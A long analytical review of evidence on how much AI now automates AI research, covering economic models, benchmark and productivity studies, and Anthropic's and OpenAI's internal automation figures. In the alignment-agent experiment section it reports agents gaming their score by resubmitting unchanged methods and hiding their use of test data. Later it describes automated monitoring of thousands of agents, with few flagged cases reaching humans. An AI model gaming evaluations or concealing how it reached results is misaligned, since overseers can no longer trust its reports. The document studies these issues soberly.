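*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary draft by two Stanford economists, directly estimates what share of the tasks in the American economy machines did at different dates. No such data existed, so the economists had ChatGPT's research tool list essential tasks that people could in principle do. The tool then estimated for each decade how far machines had taken over each task, a measurement the economists call "heroic".

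| Year | Share that machines do | Share left to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 67% |
| 1975 | 55% | 45% |
| 2000 | 72% | 28% |
| 2023 | 81% | 19% |

The share of tasks done by machines rose from a third to four fifths, yet economic growth stayed fairly steady. This may be because people gave up about a third of their remaining tasks in each period of roughly 25 years, as the last column shows. Under the fixed-recipe formula, a loss of a third always raises output per worker by about half, whether the human share falls from 67% to 45% or from 28% to 19%. Growth speeds up only if people hand over their remaining tasks at a faster rate, and for the economy as a whole that rate has been stable since 1950, or slightly lower since 2000.

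Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that limit output "weak links" and assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of only 0.3. As evidence, they note that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. As computing became plentiful, shortages of other things limited what businesses could produce.

In their model, switching a task from people to machines brings no gain by itself, because firms switch when both cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do at their own tasks. If machines had improved just as fast but taken over none of the tasks that people still did in 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Likewise, an AI company that hands over each task as soon as AI can do it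 at the same cost would notice little gain that day, but the gain would grow over the following months.

The exact numbers deserve little trust. The abstract of a February 2026 version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), put the gap between machines and people at 5 points or more, but by March the estimate was 3. If ChatGPT overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two, the minimum gap for private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The finding that the automated share rose gradually is more reliable, because an error of that size would mean it rose even more gradually.

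In Jones and Tonetti's projections, machines automate research as well as production. If machines keep improving as they have across private business, economic growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. In the slower case, it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or people keep 3% of tasks for good. A long, smooth rise in automation is therefore poor evidence about whether the last tasks will be automated.

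Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes the timing and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. A more serious limitation for AI research is that a single process in Jones and Tonetti's model automates goods and ideas together, so the automation of AI research can't get ahead of that of plumbing or nursing, although AI companies are trying to automate AI research first. The weak-link argument applies better to AI research. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives the example that computers invert matrices very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert.

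### Waves and tides

Past machines were mostly built for one job, but a new language model may get better at thousands of tasks at once. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested how this improvement spreads. In a "crashing wave", AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a "rising tide", it improves gradually at short and long tasks together.

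The researchers, from the MIT group FutureTech, started with the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks. They kept tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time, and wrote about 12,000 examples covering more than 6,600 tasks. Five models from a pool of 41 answered each example. People with experience of the work then gave the answers over 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

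Overall, 60% of the answers passed. When a task took a person ten times as long, the success rate fell by only about 7 percentage points. Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that continued, models would succeed 88% to 97% of the time on most tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues describe this projection as an upper bound.

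The same progress looks much faster when measured by the length of task that models complete at a given success rate. That length doubled every 2.7 months. But when success depends only weakly on task length, a small improvement in the success rate greatly increases the length, so Mertens and colleagues prefer to track the success rate.

In METR's tests, which are closer to AI research, success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. According to Live Science's *AI can handle tasks twice as complex every few months*, models almost always succeeded at tasks that take a person less than four minutes, but only 10% of the time at tasks of more than four hours. Mertens and colleagues calculate a slope from METR's data that is four times as steep as their own. If a model passes 60% of the time on one task, it would pass about 34% of the time on a task ten times as long with METR's slope, and 53%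 with theirs. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changes this. They suspect that the kind of task matters more, since METR used research and software problems with fairly definite answers. But computing and mathematical jobs in their own survey had almost the same gentle slope as everything else, so the subject alone can't explain the difference.

The survey's format may explain part of it. The models got all the information they needed, answered in at most 700 words, and never had to open a file or run a program. A model can write a good plan for an experiment in 700 words, but carrying out the plan may take hundreds of steps. In *How will AI automation hit*, Murray quotes Mertens's own warning against reading the success rates as the share of tasks that companies could automate today.

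Even on METR's steeper pattern, AI would still take about three and a half years to go from 10% to near-certain success on a four-hour task. Four hours is 60 times four minutes, or about six doublings, and the length of task that models could complete half the time was doubling roughly every seven months. At twice that pace, it would take less than two years. That would feel like a wave to someone whose whole job consisted of four-hour tasks, but a research company has tasks of many lengths.

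### How far the comparison holds

Some of the smoothness in Jones and Tonetti's data comes from averaging. A farmer who buys a combine harvester can stop threshing by hand in one season, but the share of threshing done by machine across all farms rises only as other farmers buy one too. Jones and Tonetti told ChatGPT to allow for this. But AI research takes place in a handful of companies, and each can give a new model to all its teams at once. If five companies of equal size did all the research, one company automating a task would raise the automated share of that task by 20 percentage points.

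The speed of past automation is an even worse guide. In the computer industry, the fastest to automate in Jones and Tonetti's data, machines took over about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, AI research would take about 66 years to go from 20% to 95% automation. Davidson's median forecast for going from 20% to 100% was 4.3 years. A forecast like his implies that AI research will automate at least 15 times as fast as the computer industry did.

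The main reason to expect such a difference is that AI could help improve later AI, whereas a threshing machine does nothing to improve the next one. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes the view that, of the reasons to expect a sudden takeoff, AI's ability to improve itself is the sharpest break with the past.

Computers are a partial precedent, because engineers have long used them to design better computers. Productivity in the computer industry grew by almost 13% a year between 1987 and 2017, about ten times as fast as in private business since 1950, but the automated share of the industry's tasks still rose over decades. Each round of improvement needed engineers to decide what to build and factories to build it. Automated AI research would need no new factory for each round, and eventually no engineers. Of the industries that Jones and Tonetti studied, software is the closest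 to AI research, and the rate at which people automate the remaining tasks in software has risen substantially over time.

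## Experiments on what AI can do in research and how much it helps

Experiments can show directly what current AI contributes to research. In some, researchers give a model a research task and grade the result. In others, they compare how much people get done with and without AI. Models now beat skilled people by a wide margin on some research tasks, but the measured gains in finished work are much smaller.

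### Research with a score

Repeating existing research takes the least judgement. In the CORE-Bench test, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun the code and reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later.

Improving a program takes more invention, though the goal is still fixed. Anthropic gives each of its new models some code that trains a small AI model, and asks the new model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The new model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4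 times faster.

Research as a whole speeds up much less than the code does. Suppose an experiment takes ten hours, five for training and five for preparing data and evaluating the result. Making the training run 52 times faster only cuts the total from ten hours to 5.1. The code for a company's largest models probably also has less room for speedup, because engineers have already worked hard on it. A person with several weeks would presumably also speed up the test's code by well over 4 times, so the test is better evidence of how quickly AI does this work than of how much better its best result is than a person's.

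Tasks in alignment research, which aims to make AI behave as its developers intend, can leave the choice of method entirely to the researcher. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten faults in small language models, such as deception, flattery, and giving in to prompts designed to get around safety training. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and get a score from a separate program. The agents could build on each other's results.

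Chen and colleagues designed the score to be hard to game. It was the geometric mean of results on three to five different tests of the same fault, so a method that failed any one test scored zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect result on two tests and none on a third would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. The agents never saw the test questions, and a method didn't count if it made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's behaviour on a further test that the agents hadn't been told about.

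For comparison, 28 experienced researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Even if all 150 were equally good, the luckiest would score about 2.6 standard deviations above its true value. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and see the agents as a source of promising methods for people to refine, in numbers no human team could match. An agent costs about $4 an hour and the researchers were paid $150, so a company can afford many failed attempts.

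The agents also did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction, so human ideas may no longer be what limits progress on problems like these. Human choices still mattered a great deal, because people had selected the faults and assembled the tests. When the agents worked towards only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to see if it would score higher by chance, and others hid their use of test data.

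Most of this work used models far smaller than the ones AI companies sell. In a trial closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples and brought it close to the released model's scores on the ten faults. Such results may not always carry over, though. In an earlier Anthropic project, agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

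### Research without a score

Much of research consists of small decisions about what to try next. Anthropic tested how well models make these decisions, using 129 moments from its researchers' own sessions with Claude, each chosen because the researcher had just taken a detour. Models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Since the researcher had taken a detour in every case, a model could win without having good judgement. With only 129 cases, each percentage also has a margin of error of about 8 points. The improvement is only weak evidence for Anthropic's claim that models' judgement is getting better.

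Whole projects are harder to grade. Some developers have sent AI-written papers to conference reviewers, and in 2025 one of three manuscripts from an AI system scored well enough to be accepted at a workshop. But acceptance depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second round of review would reject about half of the papers accepted in the first. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

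Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave the research questions behind two unpublished NeurIPS submissions to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, then asked authors from the original teams to grade the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit to spend on experiments, and full access to the web.

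The agents did all of the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised nine of the project's eleven collaborators, who had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the original authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' main weakness was judgement. One had to find a way to detect when a model's inputs no longer resemble its training data. It started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' first ideas. After testing a few signals from inside the model without success, it concluded that no such signal would work, which the author who graded the paper called "a huge leap". The other agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their budget for running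 the model unspent.

AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that Kirgis and colleagues later found. In about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to start again. This might mean AI can already recognise bad research, in which case developers could use its criticism to train better AI researchers. But since both papers deserved rejection, the team can't tell whether the AI reviewers would have accepted a good one.

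Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that one model or one set of tools caused them.

The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did well in Chen and colleagues' experiment and badly in this one. The most important difference between the set-ups is probably that Chen and colleagues' agents got a trustworthy score after every attempt. Mediocre judgement about which ideas were promising was enough, because the agents found out within the hour whether an idea worked. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves whether an experiment's results were conclusive. So AI seems to be first taking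 over the tasks where success is easy to measure, including some that require original ideas. People still have to decide what to measure and when to give up on an approach.

This boundary has exceptions. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can solve in hours or days, although it is usually easy to tell whether a bug is gone. Research that is hard to check may also be harder to hand over safely. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. A company could then believe it had automated a task that AI was doing badly.

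We don't yet know how much of AI research needs this kind of judgement. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI with poor judgement could still do most of the work. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended, and their two papers may have needed more creativity than most of it. But even incremental work includes decisions that researchers can't make from a quickly measured score, such as what goes into the next large training run.

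### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the length of task that a model can complete half the time. To estimate it, METR has the model attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by how long it takes skilled people. By this measure, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours a year after that. The length has recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months before.

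A model that manages 12 hours on this scale still fails half of the 12-hour tasks, so a company would have to check its work. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the tasks that determined the original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, and even the expanded set is nearly too easy for the best models. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview manages at least 16 hours, and a typical research project takes far longer than that.

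Research is also hard for reasons other than its length. Kirgis and colleagues' agents kept their experiments running for six days but gave up on their best ideas within the first ten hours. Most of METR's tasks have fairly definite answers, so a model could do very well on them and still be a poor judge of its own research.

### Trials with and without AI

An AI that can do a task doesn't necessarily save people time, since they have to explain the task, wait and check the result. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the first careful trial with experienced programmers, found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 16 participants had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, which were randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI. The programmers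 expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

That figure is now mainly of historical interest. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they worked on large, mature projects that had strict standards and that they knew very well. Becker and colleagues warned that the slowdown might not apply to other settings or later models. Their finding that the programmers misjudged the effect of AI by almost 40 percentage points, even after finishing the work, may stay relevant longer. It is a good reason to be wary when people at AI companies estimate their own speed-up.

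METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten programmers who had been in the first trial, and 4% less for the new recruits. In both groups, the margin of error was wide enough to include no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. Lower pay ($50 an hour, down from $150) probably made this worse.

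A made-up example shows how much this can matter. A programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. If she submits all ten, the trial will show that AI saves 26% of her time. If she holds back the two with the 90% saving because she would hate to do them by hand, it will show 10%.

AI agents also make it harder to measure how long a task takes, because a programmer may work on another task while the agent runs. METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials, and trials in which each person either always or never uses AI. As AI becomes more useful, the results of these trials will matter more, but the trials will also become less reliable because it will be harder to find people willing to work without AI.

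Records of people's work with AI avoid this problem but have others. In an exploratory analysis of such records, METR (2026) estimated that seven of its technical staff finished their AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster in January 2026. The analyst believes the staff's true productivity gain was much lower. People use AI most where it helps most, and the estimate leaves out the work they did without it. They also take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For this reason, when METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, it tried to measure how much more value they created with AI rather than how much faster they worked.

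### From more code to more software

Studies of real workplaces can follow output through to the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

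| Measure of output | Output after adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

The gain is smaller for measures closer to the finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the steps people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between AI output and the human work that follows it. If the same value applied to AI research, automating half the tasks could make research at most about 2.5 times as fast, even with unlimited AI labour. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit would be about 6 times.

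The pattern could also have other causes. Each release may contain more improvements than before, in which case counting releases understates the gain, or extra code may take more than a few months to turn into extra releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked for benefits further along, in four marketplaces for apps and other software. The supply of new apps has generally grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch hasn't increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. An AI company doesn't have to wait for users to find improvements to its own research tools, since it can use them as soon as they are ready.

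The steps people still do can also change. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 programmers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that AI should double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active programmer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company was accepting nearly as large a share of them as before, so the number accepted grew almost as much as the number submitted.

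It held up partly because people did less of the checking. The workload per reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. The company didn't undo a larger share of its changes than before, which is mildly reassuring, but He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many kinds of defects. A company in a hurry can therefore hand a step slowed by people to AI without knowing exactly what it has lost.

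The size of the gain is also uncertain. The figure of 2.09 includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company in those months. He and colleagues' main estimate, which compares programmers with their coworkers in the same month, is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. Two stricter methods give factors of 1.14 and 1.18, neither clearly different from no effect, though they probably understate gains that grow as people use AI more. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections that the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which is too little to rule out chance. This fits the slowdown that Becker and colleagues found in mature projects.

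None of these studies measures the gain for a whole AI company. By Amdahl's law, even a large gain in programming adds little to overall progress if programming is a small part of the work, and AI research also needs chips for experiments. A proper trial would need several similar AI companies, and half would have to work without AI, but none would agree to that.

Published tests are also always somewhat out of date. When Kirgis and colleagues released their results on Claude Opus 4.8 in August 2026, they were already planning to repeat the experiment with the newer Opus 5 and Fable 5. Companies can use their newest models internally before anyone outside can test them. If the length of task that AI can manage keeps doubling every four months, a study of models from eight months ago covers AI that could manage tasks only a quarter as long as the newest models can.

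## How much AI research AI does inside the companies

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does, and these cover newer models than most outside studies can. Anthropic gives the most detail, and its figures for August 2026 put automation well past the early stages but still far from the last one. People still had a part in every kind of research work the company measured, but for about a quarter of that work, AI did most of it after a general request.

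### Anthropic's index

The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic rates its research tasks on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 to AL5. If a training run crashes overnight, an engineer working at AL3, where AI "collaborates", tells the model which part of the code to look at, reads its fix and decides what to try next. At AL4, where AI "leads", she asks it to get the run going again, then supervises while it finds the fault, repairs it and restarts the run. At AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution with no human involvement.

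| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing, or less than large chunks of the task | under 10% |
| AL3 | Large chunks of the task, under close direction | 64% to 74% |
| AL4 | Most of the task, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | The whole task | 0% |

Anthropic gave only a total of more than 90% for AL3 and above, so the figures in the first two rows follow by subtraction.

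IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology news outlet, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its work. Anthropic sampled its work records, office chat messages and other documents from July 2026 and drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks. It sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the narrowest level. Claude, Anthropic's own model, then investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI took part. A separate Claude model assigned the levels of AI involvement.

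Accounts of the starting point differ slightly. Mint and Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, say that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February. Chan and colleagues say the rise began in March, from 1%, while Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes of "effectively nothing" at the start of the year. All of these can be true, in which case nearly the whole rise took place between March and August, at an average of about five percentage points a month.

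Such a fast rise doesn't require a leap in ability, because the index counts tasks that cross a line. Suppose that in March, on a finer version of the scale, Anthropic's tasks had been spread evenly between 3.0 and 4.0, and that a task had to reach 4.0 to count as led by AI. If AI then improved by a quarter of a level on every task, the share led by AI would have risen from zero to a quarter by August. A large improvement on a quarter of the tasks and none on the rest would have produced the same figure. We would need each month's full spread of ratings to tell the two cases apart.

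The distinction between AL3 and AL4 is a matter of judgement, and a Claude model made that judgement. Most of Anthropic's work is at AL3, so small grading errors could matter a lot. If the model wrongly graded one in five AL3 tasks as AL4, the true share at AL4 would be about 10% instead of 26%. February's figure of under 1% is somewhat reassuring, since a grader with that error rate should have put more tasks at AL4 then, unless hardly any had reached AL3. Staff could settle the question by grading a random sample of their own tasks.

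The choice of records may also push the figure up. Logs capture everything agents do but miss some of what researchers do, such as dropping a bad idea on the way to work. A list of tasks from July also includes a lot of the work that AI had made easy by then, because people ask for more of it.

Converting the index into an automation share requires further guesses. If the weights in the index match human hours, and supervising a task takes an eighth as long as doing it, AI saves about 23% of the hours through the work it leads. If AI also saves a fifth of the human time on work at AL3, the total is about 36%, and if it saves half, the total is about 55%. So Anthropic's automation share could plausibly be between a quarter and somewhat more than half.

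Different kinds of research probably vary widely around that average. In one week of July, according to Raj, safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, but about 12% of the power used for AI-driven research. The AI-driven share of computing power was therefore about twice as high in safety work as in AI research overall. One possible reason is that much safety research uses small models and quick tests, which suit agents, while the largest training runs use a lot of computing power and people direct them more closely.

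### Why the share of code is so much higher

AI's share of Anthropic's code is three times as high as the company's index. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Several other leading companies say AI writes most of their new code, according to Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND. Google makes a broader claim, quoted by Chan and colleagues, that its staff use AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". This is vague enough to describe a company at almost any level of automation.

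The share of code that AI writes leaves out work that isn't coding, which is why AI could write 90% of the invented team of ten's code while taking over only a quarter of the team's work by cost. The share can also overstate how much of the coding AI has taken over. Suppose a team used to write 1,000 lines a week by hand and now produces 5,000, of which people write 500. AI's share of the code is 90%, but people still write half as much as before. Of AI's 4,500 lines, 500 replace human work, and the other 4,000 are extra tests, charts and small tools that nobody would have written without AI.

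A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes this argument about Anthropic and guesses that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code. One reader questioned this, arguing that if the count includes only code accepted into the company's main repositories, somebody must have thought it worth keeping. That rules out useless code, but not the low-stakes code that Kwa described.

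Another comment on Redwood Research's blog goes further and calls the fraction of work done by AI a "relatively useless" measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. The objection applies to Anthropic's index as well as to code. It is a good reason to fix the list of tasks at a stated date, but it doesn't make the shares worthless. How close a company is to doing without people depends on which necessary tasks still need them, and a share based on a sensible list gives at least a rough idea of that.

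### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. The term means a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, by the company's own measurements, it met the goal on time.

By this definition, an intern can still need a lot of help. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether its agents succeeded at the tasks that researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, for both easy and hard tasks. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If agents hypothetically succeeded at 70% of such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 35% without help. Interventions also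 vary in how much time they take, from a one-line correction to a new plan.

Even these success rates are probably higher than they would be across all tasks, because OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It is often harder to tell whether an experiment has answered its question than whether a repaired program runs, so the omitted tasks probably include many of the more open-ended ones. Tasks of a few days are also several times longer than those of four to eight hours. OpenAI says that its agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so the intern presumably needs the most steering on the longest tasks in its definition.

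OpenAI also compared the hours its agents run with the hours its research staff work. Before June 2026, the agents ran for fewer hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 hours for every hour of human work, or about 76% of all hours. This ratio could understate or overstate how much of the work is automated, because an agent might spend five minutes on code that would take an engineer a morning, or spend the whole night watching a training run that needed no attention. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly treats the ratio as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, rather than how many researchers they could replace.

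Use of agents also varies widely among OpenAI's researchers. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, but the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Automation can therefore spread within a company for some time even if the models stop improving, as typical researchers start to work like the heaviest users. But some of the difference must come from the kind of work they do, since not everybody has tasks that can keep dozens of agents busy.

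OpenAI's researchers are asking colleagues for technical help less often. This is a small detail, but it is better evidence of AI replacing people than agent hours or lines of code, which can rise without anybody doing less. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. Researchers also post fewer questions in one of the main internal help channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions have gone.

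### The work that people keep

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Its records of agent use fit this description. When the company sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's list of research tasks, it found that every category had grown since January, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. The amount of text is a poor measure of planning, though, since a decision to drop a project takes one sentence while its code takes thousands of lines. If AI had started to make such decisions, these data would hardly show it.

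Anthropic draws a similar boundary. It divides building a leading model into engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, and research, where people keep a larger share of the work. According to the summary by gentic.news, people are still better at choosing which problems matter and recognising when an approach is a dead end. Kirgis and colleagues saw agents working alone struggle with both.

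An outside review by METR reached much the same view in autumn 2026. After 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research, METR found that human researchers remain in control and mostly use AI as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he summarized one of them: AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Sarma and colleagues consider a somewhat higher level of autonomy across the whole industry, and report that no AI system that a company has disclosed sets its own research agenda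 or designs its own successors.

People also check AI's work, and they are finding it harder to keep up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review now limits the speed of Anthropic's engineering. A company in this position can hire more reviewers, accept less code or let AI do more of the reviewing, but only the last option raises the share of work that AI does.

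Anthropic already relies mostly on AI for safety checks. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, too many for people to watch. An automatic monitor examines each action before an agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system looks at what agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. These systems look for dangerous behaviour rather than bad research, but they show how little people can end up checking themselves while still formally in charge.

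### Figures that could be compared

Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 3.1 agent-days can't be compared directly, and there is even less evidence for most other companies. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by AI companies or the leading makers of their hardware on the automation share, the computing power used for AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas.

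The first gap would be the easiest to close, because Anthropic already rates its work by Epoch AI's levels and OpenAI already sorts its agents' output by Epoch AI's list of tasks. The companies could make their shares comparable by rating the same tasks at the same levels and weighting them by the human hours each task took at a stated date. They would also need a common grader, preferably not a model made by either company, and people to check a sample of the ratings.

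Data on ideas would be harder to collect but might be more informative. A company could record whether a person or an AI proposed each change that went into a new model, and roughly how much the change improved it. If AI proposed 30 of 40 changes, but the ten from people brought 80% of the improvement, AI's share would be 75% by number and 20% by value. Credit would often be hard to divide, since a researcher may get an idea from an AI agent's failed experiment, but even a rough record would show whether AI was taking over the most valuable part of the work.

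Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to give officials and outside auditors standard reports that include the fraction of research contributions AI produces. They also want to know how companies divide their research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI workers. Without the spending breakdown, an outsider can't tell whether a company where AI produces a large share of the research is short of researchers or short of chips.

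Access for outsiders only partly solves the problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so it matters more that other researchers can't examine it. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other developers speed up too, and he has promised a report with the company's own analysis. His argument is reasonable for the details of particular methods, but much weaker for an automation share broken down by kind of task, which would give a rival little help in building a better model.

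## How much faster AI progress has become

AI could take over much of a company's research without making its models improve any faster, so the pace of progress has to be measured separately. The most thorough attempt is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and that AI's help with research is probably the main reason.

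### What METR saw and measured

METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi, a newsletter that quotes the report at length, they saw test scores for Anthropic's unreleased models, past figures on its training efficiency, its training compute in many areas, its headcount and its spending on AI agents. They also saw which employees Anthropic credited with which advances, and interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. Globaia, a site that charts trends in AI, adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it splits its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR reached any conclusions about it.

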